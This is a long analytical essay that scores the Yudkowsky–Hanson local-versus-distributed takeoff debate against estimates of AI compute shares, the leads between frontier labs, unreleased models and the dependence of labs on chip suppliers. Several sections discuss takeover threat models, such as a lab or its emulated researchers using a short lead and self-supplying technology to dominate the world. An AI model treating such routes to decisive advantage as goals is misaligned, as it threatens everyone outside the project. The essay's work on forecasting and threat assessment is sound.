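About 10 million running H100-equivalents were outside the five labs. Some belonged to the labs' parent companies. Meta used about 0.8 million for other purposes, mainly recommending posts and advertisements. Google used perhaps 0.7 million for its own products, not counting what it rented out. Microsoft also ran OpenAI's models for its own customers, on machines that OpenAI doesn't control. This may have taken up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's whole fleet.

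Epoch AI hasn't tried to account for the remaining computing power, but lists likely uses. Smaller developers train language models, and many companies run open-weight models, which anyone can download. Others use AI chips to generate pictures and video, study proteins or control robots. Little of this work competes directly with a frontier lab today, but the chips could be used differently. If a leading lab's methods leaked, a follower with enough money could rent some of these chips to apply those methods.

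Parent companies could also move chips to their labs. If Google had closed its cloud business, turned off the AI in its search engine and given all its running chips to Google DeepMind, the lab would have had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is about twice as much as OpenAI had, but only 21 per cent of the world's running compute.

In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and half to serve around a billion users. In 2024, it used more for research and training than for serving users, and most of that research and training compute went to experiments rather than the final training runs for released models. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training in 2025. Epoch AI very roughly estimates from Alphabet's accounts that Google DeepMind had about a million H100-equivalents for research, similar to OpenAI's 0.9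 million.

The experiments matter most for Yudkowsky's picture because labs find their next improvements by running them. But even if OpenAI stopped serving customers, its research compute would only about double. That might be enough to pull ahead of one rival, but OpenAI would still have 11 per cent of the world's compute.

A company can own the largest AI data centre and still be behind in total compute. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists SpaceX's Colossus 2 as the world's largest, yet the company's lab had the least compute of the five at the end of 2025, and SpaceX now rents out part of what it has built. Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, found that the record size had doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that sites belonging to Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had each held the record for a time. A bigger site lets a lab train a bigger model in one place, but it is weak evidence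 of the lab's total compute, because experiments and customer requests can run at many smaller sites.

### What happens if two labs keep outgrowing the world

The shares given so far are for a single date, and they have been changing. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute about tripled in 2025, while the five labs' stock about quadrupled. If the number of chips in operation grew at the same rate as the number sold, the five labs' share of the total rose from about 27 per cent to 38 per cent in one year.

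Epoch AI projected the combined compute share of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs it thinks most likely to sustain rapid growth in compute. The projection starts them at 20 per cent of the world's compute, slightly above their estimated 18 per cent at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their share grows by a third each year, from 20 per cent to 27, 36, 47, 63 and then 84 per cent after five years. They would pass half after a little more than three years.

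The assumed rate of world growth may be too high. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that quarterly sales of compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's stock grew at that rate and the two labs' compute still quadrupled each year, they would hold 80 per cent of the total in about three years. But slower growth in the supply of chips would probably slow the two labs as well.

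The projection can't hold for six years, because by then the two labs would need 112 per cent of the world's compute. Even in the fifth year, everyone else's compute could grow by only 28 per cent while the two labs quadrupled theirs. Google and Meta, which own their chips, would have to stop adding many for their own use. Competition for chips has already pushed up prices, and the hourly cost of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026.

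Once the two labs used most of the world's chips, they could grow only about as fast as the world made new ones. To keep quadrupling their computing power, they would need spending on data centres to more than double every year. That spending was already approaching a trillion dollars a year in 2026, nearly 1 per cent of world output. Epoch AI thinks it could keep growing that fast only if AI dramatically sped up the economy. Before then, the labs' revenue might stop growing fast enough to pay for the chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's building plans to argue that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the first thing to slow the labs down.

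Dylan Patel, the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the change to come sooner. *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, an article from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, reports his forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's available AI compute by 2028. He expects them to take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, and he expects that capacity to soon exceed everything built before because the new chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. The two labs could therefore quickly approach half of the total. But they would need more than half of the new capacity in 2028 to pass that mark, because other buyers get the better chips too.

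### Scoring the test

OpenAI had about 11 per cent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. No plausible error in the estimate would raise that share to half. Even if OpenAI's compute was at the top of its estimated range and only 12 million chips were running worldwide, its share would have been 18 per cent.

The five labs' 38 per cent share is low enough to count as distributed. OpenAI's share is just over the 10 per cent limit for a single project, but the estimate ranges from 8 to 14 per cent of 16 million, so OpenAI may be under the limit. The end of 2025 is best scored as distributed, by a small margin.

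That score may already be out of date. If the five labs' compute outgrows the world's by as much in 2026 as it did in 2025, they will end the year with about 51 per cent of the world's compute, and the result will change to "neither". Growth shared among the labs can't then change it to "local", because that would require one lab to pull ahead of the others. Even at the end of Epoch AI's five-year projection, two equal labs would each have about 42 per cent of the world's compute.

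## How far the leading lab is ahead of the next

No lab has close to half of the world's compute, so a local takeoff would need one lab to get far ahead of rivals with similar machines. A lead is the time a follower needs to match the leader's current ability. People often quote leads in points or percentages, but a three-point margin means little unless we know how long the follower will take to gain those points.

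### Turning scores into months

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, combines more than 50 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, into one score that can be used to compare models released a year apart. A single benchmark is less suitable because old benchmarks become too easy for new models and new ones are too hard for older models. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Since then the best score has risen by 14 points a year, or one point every 26 days.

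The cleanest way to measure a lead is to count the days from the leading model's release until another lab matches its score. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, and Google DeepMind's first model at that level, Gemini 3 Pro, followed 103 days later. The table applies this measure to three OpenAI models that each led the index on release. It uses Epoch AI's scores up to the end of July 2026 and an October score for Google's latest match. Scores within half a point count as a match.

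| Months needed to match | GPT-5 (August 2025) | GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 3.4 | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| SpaceX's AI division | 6.4 | over 7.5 | over 3 |
| Meta | 8.0 | over 7.5 | over 3 |
| Chinese developers | 8.0 | 7.1 | over 3 |

Anthropic caught up faster each time, while Google took longer to match the most recent model than any earlier one. SpaceX and Meta needed six to eight months to match GPT-5, and neither had matched GPT-5.2 Pro by the end of July.

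These figures are less exact than they look. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.97, 0.03 points below GPT-5, so without the half-point allowance Anthropic's lag would be 6.0 months instead of 3.6. Existing scores also change when Epoch AI adds benchmarks and recalculates. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.2 Pro by 2.4 points in the figures from about May 2026, but by August it was half a point behind.

Analysts usually measure a lab's lead by how long ago it reached the follower's current score, because they can't yet know how long the follower will take to catch up. The result jumps with every release. In early September 2026 Google's best score was 157, a level OpenAI had passed six months earlier. On 13 October Google released Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in the 23 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*. No lab had reached that level before August, so Google's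 lag fell from six months to less than three in about six weeks. This method also underestimates the lead when the leader is speeding up.

On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, against 169 for OpenAI's best model at the time and 166 for Google's. At 14 points a year, Anthropic was a little over four months ahead of OpenAI and nearly seven ahead of Google. But the record had risen by between 8 and 12 points in the previous five months, and at that faster pace Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was only two to three months. The size of the rise is uncertain because recalculation probably accounts for part of it. The score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, went from 166 to 169 without any new release.

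A five-point lead is unlikely to be due to measurement error. Bogaart and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a 99 per cent chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which scored three points lower, and a 72 per cent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which had the same rounded score. OpenAI responded within weeks by releasing GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists that model and Fable 5.2 as the top two on the index.

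### Chinese labs and open-weight models

One Chinese release can support two quite different estimates of China's lag. The Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157, on 16 July 2026. That was 4.4 months after OpenAI passed the same level, but 7.1 months after the release of GPT-5.2 Pro, which no earlier Chinese model had matched. The 4.4-month figure measures the lag on the day of a strong release, when it is smallest.

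Estimates for open-weight models have a similar problem. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that they trailed the best models by 3 months and 7 points on average. Its estimate for January to May 2026 was 4 months and 8 points. But the best score takes nearly 7 months to rise by 8 points, so 4 months looks low. Individual releases also suggest a longer lag. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, matched GPT-5 after 8.4 months. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 152 in June 2026, 7 months after Google passed that level.

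On Epoch AI's separate index for cybersecurity, the best open-weight model in October was GLM-5.3, with a score of 160. The leaders had reached 171. GLM-5.3 scored between two OpenAI models from March and April, so it was six to seven months behind.

Benchmark scores probably understate how far the followers are behind. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the Chinese lag at about eight months, rather than the usual estimate of three to six, because Chinese models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use. A small experiment also suggests this. In October, Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. No model reliably met Epoch's standard, but the best closed models did well on clearly defined coding and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with those.

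Second Thoughts also suggests that Chinese progress would slow if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, since Chinese developers learn partly from American models. If so, an eight-month lag doesn't mean that China would reach the same level eight months later on its own.

### How often first place changes hands

First place on the ECI passed between labs four times in 2025. Google took it from OpenAI on 31 March, OpenAI took it back on 16 April, Google regained it on 18 November, and OpenAI regained it on 11 December. The lead changed at least three more times in 2026. Anthropic took it with Claude Fable 5 in June, OpenAI had regained it with GPT-6 Astra by October, and Anthropic retook it with Fable 5.2 in November.

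Individual models lose the lead even more often. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models from February 2024 to June 2026, and half led for about seven weeks or less. GPT-4 had led for 352 days before that, and no model since has led for more than 98.

These counts overstate the competition between labs, because OpenAI's new models often displaced its own earlier ones. Between 31 March 2025 and 9 June 2026, OpenAI held first place for 396 of 435 days, and Google held it twice, for 16 and 23 days. A lab can therefore hold first place for most of a year with a lead of only a few months.

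The number of changes in the lead also depends on which version of the index one uses. The June 2026 figures put Claude Fable 5 slightly behind GPT-5.5 Pro, which would postpone Anthropic's rise to first place. The May figures put Google ahead for two weeks in February and March, which adds two changes. Margins this small are weak evidence of which lab is winning.

### Leaders in one skill

The lab that leads overall may trail in the skill that matters most. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee split the index by subject soon after Astra's release. Astra led overall by 166 to Fable 5.1's 164 and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. Most AI research involves writing and running code, so Anthropic's researchers may have had the more useful tool even while OpenAI led overall.

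The same split appeared in November on GDPx, a SemiAnalysis benchmark with 206 tasks in eleven fields, from chip design to law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering.

Users' opinions can differ from the scores too. Second Thoughts reported that in early 2026 nearly all insiders thought Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered, especially coding agents, which carry out long programming jobs on their own. OpenAI ranked first on the ECI throughout those months. By late spring, insiders were shifting back towards OpenAI's tools, and Second Thoughts judged the race too close to call.

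Another ranking relies on ordinary users, who compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In the March ratings that Stanford HAI (2026) reported, Anthropic came first with 1,503, and xAI and Google were both less than ten points behind. OpenAI had 1,481, while the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek had 1,449 and 1,424. These are Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. A model that is D points ahead should win this share of the votes:

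1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI equates to 53 per cent of the votes between the two, and its 79-point lead over DeepSeek to 61 per cent. OpenAI ranked fourth on this measure in a month when it ranked first on the ECI. Votes can't measure a lead in work that voters seldom ask for or can't judge. For example, two models that both write good emails may differ greatly in how well they design chips.

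Benchmarks also hide leads once models have nearly solved them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9 per cent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A rival could be far more capable and still beat those scores by two percentage points at most. Stanford HAI found that tests meant to stay difficult for years now last only months. Combining many tests helps, but the order of the top models depends mostly on the few tests that remain hard.

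### Models the public cannot use

A takeoff depends most on the models a lab's own researchers can use, and they get new models before the public does. Nobody outside the labs knows how much earlier, but a few cases give a minimum. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it 117 days later. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on the index during the last 16 days of that wait, although OpenAI already had a version of o3. That change of leader may reflect OpenAI's release schedule more than Google's ability.

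Anthropic previewed a model called Claude Mythos in April 2026. That spring, Second Thoughts wrote that only Anthropic's engineers and people doing cybersecurity work could use it. Anthropic's next record-setting public model, Claude Fable 5, came out about two months after the preview. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners only 13 days before it gave it to everyone else.

These waits range from two weeks to nearly four months, and the labs had working models before they told anyone about them. If the leader held its models back for four months and the nearest rival for two weeks, the true lead would be three and a half months longer than the public one, which is about as long as Anthropic and Google each took to match GPT-5.

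*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* points out that a project gives up income if it doesn't sell its innovations, and that rivals who do sell theirs may then outcompete it. But the project also keeps the benefit of its innovations to itself. A lab might therefore be willing to reserve a model for its own use for a few months, but not for years.

### Results that arrived together

Discoveries made with unreleased models give a second measure of the lead that doesn't depend on release dates. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in computer science. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of simple conditions. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. According to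 Anthropic's paper on its faster algorithm, an internal Claude model made the core discovery on 16 October without human input. OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October.

Anthropic's date is when it found its algorithm and OpenAI's is when it announced its refutation, so the ten days between them don't measure Anthropic's lead. OpenAI's model may have found its proof first. Even so, the results make a long lead in this kind of mathematics less likely. If Anthropic's internal models had been six months ahead and both labs had been working on the problem, OpenAI's refutation should have arrived in the spring of 2027. Anthropic can't have started in response to OpenAI's announcement, because it already had its algorithm by then.

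The other example is weaker. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and then coordinated the announcement, so the shared date is little evidence of when either made its discovery. They also didn't name the algorithms, and they may have found different weaknesses.

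People notice coincidences like these, but when only one lab could have found a result, there is no pair to compare. The coincidences are good evidence that two labs are close in a particular skill, but they don't rule out a large lead elsewhere. They also provide no evidence about Google, Meta or SpaceX.

### Yudkowsky's three cases

Whether a short lead can grow into a long one depends on how discoveries build on one another. In a comment on Hanson's post "Total Tech Wars", Yudkowsky distinguished three cases.

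In a smooth landscape, no participant dominates the others, even if none shares its technology. In a steep one, secrecy lets one participant pull ahead through compound growth, but sharing prevents this because the leader then controls only a small part of the progress that everyone uses. In a landscape with cliffs, sharing doesn't stop one participant from pulling ahead. The participants may share everything they know up to some date, and one may then make a discovery that gives it the option of taking over the world. A participant could also leave the agreement and keep its own discoveries secret while still reading everyone else's.

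Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology was probably steep and that AI had cliffs. He added that self-fulfilling prophecies are possible only in the steep case, where participants who expect their rivals to hoard will hoard too, and so create the race they feared. Hanson replied that any technology can look winner-take-all if people expect others to treat it that way. He said Yudkowsky would need a very good additional argument to claim that AI was far more winner-take-all than any earlier technology, and Hanson hadn't seen one yet.

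The past two years fit the smooth case fairly well. Second Thoughts notes that leading American labs now rarely publish their advances, yet rivals have kept catching up within months. But the landscape could also be steep, with leaks replacing voluntary sharing.

The arrival of reasoning models came closest to being a cliff. OpenAI's o1-mini raised the record by 6.6 points in September 2024, more than any other new leader since GPT-4. DeepSeek's R1, from China, passed it 130 days later. So a large discovery put OpenAI about four months ahead of a competitor with much less computing power, and OpenAI didn't use those months to build a lead that DeepSeek couldn't close. A later discovery could still be a cliff, particularly if it let an AI do most of the research that leads to the next discovery.

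### What a one-day lead could be worth

In "Total Nano Domination", posted on 27 November 2008, Yudkowsky imagines an international race to emulate human brains. Countries share some results and keep others private, and the winner finishes only one day ahead. But nanotechnology has already produced computers fast enough to run the winner's emulated researchers at 10,000 times human speed, so they do 10,000 days of work, or about 27 years, before anyone else's emulations can start.

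The leading team's emulations can also speed up. After an hour, which is about a year for them, they might raise their speed to 100,000 times human speed and fix some of their own faults. After another hour, which is more than ten years for them, they might reach a million times human speed. Meanwhile, the other teams' emulations are still having seizures and losing their memories.

At about 110 times human speed, a three-month lead amounts to the same 27 years, since 91 days times 110 is roughly 10,000 days. Today's leads are much longer than a day, so a lab would need a far smaller speed-up than Yudkowsky's emulations to gain as much from its lead.

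This calculation assumes that only the leader has the speed-up throughout its lead. If all the labs became ten times faster together, a follower could do three months of catching up in about nine days. Someone who looked only at the dates might think the labs had drawn closer, although the follower would still have just as much work to do. Faster researchers would also have to wait for experiments that take a fixed amount of computing time.

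Yudkowsky didn't offer the emulation race as a forecast, and he gave conditions under which a head start would bring no special advantage. For example, computers might still be so slow when the first good emulations arrived that the emulations ran at a hundredth of human speed.

The leader also needs time to turn its advantage into power. Earlier in the post he imagined a hundred groups trying to build self-replicating machines, with one succeeding a week before the rest. Such machines might spread across the Earth in two days, but he thought a week might be nowhere near enough, because the group would also have to design weapons or some other means of control. The machines would probably improve by stages, first making a quarter of their own parts, then half, then nearly all, so there would be no point at which one country had them and the others had nothing comparable. AI that takes over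 research one kind of task at a time would give rivals a similar chance to respond.

### Scoring the test

A local takeoff would require a leader more than two years ahead, or a lead that stays constant in months while progress speeds up. No lab is that far ahead, and OpenAI's lead didn't stay constant, since the time Anthropic took to match OpenAI's models fell from 3.6 months to 1.5. Anthropic's current lead is too new to judge. If it is still two or three months in late 2027, and the record score is still rising by more than 20 points a year, that would be evidence for a local takeoff.

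In a distributed takeoff, many developers should catch up within six months and the leader should change often. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do catch up within six months, and the leader does keep changing. SpaceX, Meta and the best Chinese developers usually take six to eight months, just over the limit but well short of the year that the "neither" column requires. The public scores therefore narrowly fit a distributed takeoff.

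Unreleased models could easily reverse that. If the leading labs have private models about four months ahead of their public ones, and trailing developers have no similar unreleased models, an eight-month lag becomes a year. The takeoff would then be neither local nor distributed, with a small group of labs close to one another and everyone else well behind.

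## Whether a lab could manage without the chip supply chain

Every frontier lab depends on other companies for its chips, and those companies could in principle stop selling to it. Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed in 2008 that this kind of dependence makes a local takeoff harder, but disagreed about whether a project would ever escape it.

### Doing everything in-house

Engelbart's team had to buy its chips from Intel and its power from the electric company. In *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky pointed out that the team couldn't improve the chips or make the electricity cheaper as long as others produced them. A project's improvements compound only through the work it does itself, so the more it makes in-house, the better its chance of compound growth while everyone else makes no progress.

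Yudkowsky thought advanced nanotechnology might remove this limit. A factory that assembles things from atoms could make its own solar cells, gather raw materials nearby and copy itself, so that it "swallows its own supply chain". He guessed that if someone sent a modern computer and all its software back to 1950, even the Soviet Union couldn't use it to take over the world, because computing gets its power from an industry of chip factories that didn't exist yet. One nanofactory with a library of designs might have been enough. A frontier model is much more like the computer, since anyone who took its parameters back to 1950 would have nothing to run them on.

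Yudkowsky also thought that self-supplying technologies make races unstable, even between equals. Today a laboratory can announce a battery that is 50 per cent better and nobody hears of it again, because it costs too much to manufacture. If a country could refit all its weapons with the new battery in five minutes, the same announcement might start a military crisis.

Before the debate, Hanson (2001) had argued in *Dreams of Autarky* that futurists habitually expect too much autarky, the ability to produce everything one needs without trading partners. He blamed our evolution in small, self-sufficient tribes. For example, enthusiasts kept predicting space colonies that would import almost nothing from Earth, although a self-sufficient colony in Antarctica would be easier to build and hardly anyone wants one. A "local singularity", his name then for a local takeoff, needs a powerful technology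 that advances without help from any other field, and he didn't think the world had ever seen one. He granted that autarky was physically possible but expected people to keep rejecting it, because isolated groups become more capable over time but connected ones stay far ahead.

This is a good argument against a lab that cuts itself off, but a lab could also keep its discoveries secret and go on buying everything else. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post worried about companies like Google because they took from the rest of the world without giving back everything they built. Depending on chip suppliers restrains such a lab only when the suppliers can refuse to sell to it, charge so much that they capture the gains, or sell the same chips to its rivals.

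### From the lithography machine to the power station

Making an AI chip starts with lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines that use it. Taiwan's TSMC buys these machines and makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced logic chips, the ones that do the calculating.

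A fast logic chip sits idle if data reaches it slowly, so it needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of vertically stacked memory chips. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. The next step is advanced packaging, which places the logic and memory side by side on a base with thousands of tiny wires. TSMC also does most of this packaging. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, combines two large logic chips with eight stacks of memory.

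Nvidia designs chips but doesn't manufacture them. It sells about 90 per cent of data-centre graphics chips, but that figure leaves out the chips Google designs with Broadcom and those Amazon designs for itself. Nvidia's share of the world's high-bandwidth memory is probably a better guide to its share of all AI chips. Epoch AI assumes that share is 52 per cent in 2026 and 44 per cent in 2027.

The times in the table are rough, and they assume a supplier that already knows how to do the work.

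| Step | Main suppliers | Concentration | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced lithography machines | ASML | One company makes them all | One to two years |
| Fabrication | TSMC, then Samsung and Intel | TSMC has about 90 per cent | Two to four years for a new factory |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Three companies make nearly all of it | About a year to convert a factory, two to three to build one |
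| Advanced packaging | TSMC and a few others | TSMC does most of it | One to two years |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google with Broadcom, Amazon, AMD | Nvidia uses about half of all high-bandwidth memory | Two to three years for a new design |
| Servers | A dozen or more assemblers | No one company dominates | Months |
| Data centres | Hyperscalers and many developers | Five companies own about 70 per cent of AI compute | One to two years |
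| Electricity | Many utilities, or a site's own turbines | Usually one utility in each place | Months to several years |

The chip supply chain has the fewest suppliers at the top, where they are hardest for a lab to replace. A lab could hire a different server assembler next quarter, but money alone won't get it a replacement for ASML.

Electricity is the input a lab can most easily supply for itself. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 would use about 17 terawatt-hours if run continuously for a year, roughly 0.4 per cent of American generation. SpaceX's AI division has run gas turbines at its Memphis sites rather than wait for the grid. But it bought the turbines, and three companies make most of the large ones, so generating its own power reduces a lab's dependence on suppliers less than it seems to.

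### Two years without new chips

Suppose a lab with 1.74 million H100-equivalents, OpenAI's estimated stock at the end of 2025, could buy no more chips but kept its data centres and electricity supply. If a tenth of its remaining chips failed each year, about half would still work after six and a half years. The lab could keep running for a long time, but it would miss a lot of growth in computing power.

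If a rival of the same size grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate that Bogaart and colleagues give for the world's new capacity, the two would compare like this:

- After one year, the rival would have 4.4 million H100-equivalents and the lab 1.6 million.
- After two years, the rival would have 10.9 million and the lab 1.4 million, a ratio of nearly eight to one.

If the rival's compute quadrupled each year, as the five labs' combined compute did in 2025, the ratio after two years would be about twenty to one.

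The lab's models would still improve, because better methods get more out of the same chips. The cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to Stewart (2026) in the 8 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware, which the lab wouldn't get. If better methods alone tripled what a chip could do each year, the lab's effective computing power would grow 2.7-fold a year (3 × 0.9) and the rival's 7.5-fold (3 × 2.5). After two years, the lab would be where the rival had been a year earlier. If better methods multiplied what a chip could do by six each year, the lab would be nine months behind after two years.

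The lab could also turn customers away and use the chips that served them for research. This would roughly double its research compute, which makes up for about nine months of lost growth, but the lab could only do this once and would lose the revenue from those customers.

The estimate of nine to twelve months is probably too low, because it assumes that both labs have the same new methods. Labs find those methods by running experiments, and a lab cut off from new chips would have only an eighth of its rival's compute for them. It would have to hope that other labs' discoveries leaked. Even so, the lab would probably decline slowly without new chips, whereas losing electricity would stop it the same day.

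### China's forced experiment

Huawei has had to try to manage without parts of the chip supply chain, with the backing of a large country. American export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, uses older ones. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese replacements for the missing machines until after 2030.

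In 2026 Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend AI chips, and Nvidia will make about 5.9 million AI chips. Each Ascend chip is also much less powerful, so Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

Even that small output depends on foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found logic from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before controls on memory took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects these to run out this year. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and Huawei designed them for reading the user's request, the part of a model's work that slower memory affects least. With Chinese high-bandwidth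 memory alone, Huawei's output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied satellite pictures of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres they found in China. They counted the cooling towers, used the amount of heat the towers could remove to work out how much power the buildings could use, and inferred from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. They estimate the campus's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 7 per cent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Their range is 36,000 to 141,000, and even the top of it is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

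China does have plenty of electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, describe a vast expansion of its power supply that could help it narrow the gap. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the chips at Horinger use 170 megawatts, which works out at about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Nvidia's GB200 servers provide nearly three times as many. Cheap power lets Huawei tolerate inefficient chips, but it doesn't help SMIC make more of them.

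DeepSeek's experience shows how hard it can be to replace Nvidia's chips even when Chinese ones are available. The company tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that DeepSeek was then also generating most of its models' output on Western chips. Training on Chinese chips may be getting easier. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips.

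Chinese labs also have access to foreign compute because they rent data centres abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) gives an estimate of about 1 million H100-equivalents of rented compute in 2026, more than Huawei will make all year. In November the US Commerce Department issued a rule to close this route. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) calculates that strict enforcement of such controls would raise the American advantage in 2027 from six times the compute available to Chinese firms to twelve times. By 2030 the advantage could be between five and seventeen times, depending on how quickly Chinese factories expand. Trade could matter more than domestic production for years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million imported H200s, an older Nvidia chip, would give China more computing power than it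 could produce domestically until at least 2028.

So Hanson's point about autarky holds up well. Yet the best Chinese models trail the American ones by only about seven or eight months, far less than a twenty-fifth of the chip output would suggest. This lag is close to the loss in the worked example and probably has a similar cause, since Chinese labs had few chips but could still learn from everyone else's methods and models. Nobody has tried the harsher test of a lab with few chips and no access to outside ideas.

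The rest of China's economy is exposed to chip shortages too. Stewart reported that for every $1,000 buyers in China spend on finished goods and services, $15.20 goes to chipmakers, compared with $5.70 in the United States. By this measure, China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States. The measure includes payments to Chinese chipmakers and covers every product with chips in it, so it indicates how much a shortage would raise prices rather than how long a Chinese lab would last.

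The United States couldn't manage alone either. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that American chipmakers get more than 5 per cent of their equipment and materials from China, which also has about 90 per cent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* counts TSMC as within the American sphere of influence because it relies on equipment from the United States and its allies. That reliance gives Washington leverage over TSMC, but it also shows how many countries the supply chain runs through. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) concludes that only a coalition could match China's scale. If making frontier chips takes an alliance of countries, a single lab is very far from being able to make them.

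### Chip designs and robot factories

Some labs already belong to companies that design their own chips. Google owned the most AI compute at the end of 2025 thanks to its TPUs, according to Epoch AI, and Broadcom doubled its shipments of TPU computing power in one quarter of 2026. Amazon also makes its own chips in large numbers, while Meta and Microsoft make far fewer. A company with its own design no longer has to pay Nvidia's prices or wait for Nvidia's chips, but it still has to wait for manufacturing capacity at TSMC and compete for the same memory.

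An AI that designed better chips would still depend on the same factories to make them. Epoch AI assumes five months between starting a wafer and finishing a Huawei chip, and Cottier and Bye assume four more before the chip is working in a data centre. Even if the AI finished each design instantly, it would wait about nine months to run on the new chips. The gains could still compound at that pace, but rivals would have plenty of time to order better chips of their own, and TSMC would learn something from every design it manufactured.

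Robots that build and run factories would change more, because they could eventually take over the steps for which a lab depends on others. Yudkowsky expected self-copying machines to arrive in stages, and thought a machine that made nearly all of its own parts might still need "one last expensive computer chip" from outside. He was writing about nanotechnology, but the description fits a robot factory in 2026 fairly well. The chip is the hardest part to make in-house, so it would probably be the last thing the factory stopped buying.

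In the comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted, Hanson also objected that full automation doesn't have to mean local production, because one group can automate lithography and another memory, and they can ship parts to each other. Yudkowsky replied that computers didn't work like that, since a typical machine did its own hard calculations instead of sending them to specialised processors far away, and even supercomputers were mostly made of ordinary chips. Computing has since moved Hanson's way, because anyone who asks a frontier model a question now relies on specialised processors far away to do the calculation.

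Still, firms benefit from specialising and trading partly because people take years to learn a skill and companies take decades to build up expertise. An AI that could copy a lithography engineer's skill as easily as a file would weaken that reason to trade. But it would also have to build the lithography machines, and ASML builds its machines with parts from hundreds of other firms.

### Software on the chips a lab already has

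Yudkowsky's other answer was that a lab might already have enough chips. In his post "Hard Takeoff" he argued that hardware had advanced far beyond anyone's understanding of how to think with it. Neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, while the processors of 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second. He suspected that if somebody found the right design for a mind, a midsize cluster would be enough for high-grade thinking at far more than human speed.

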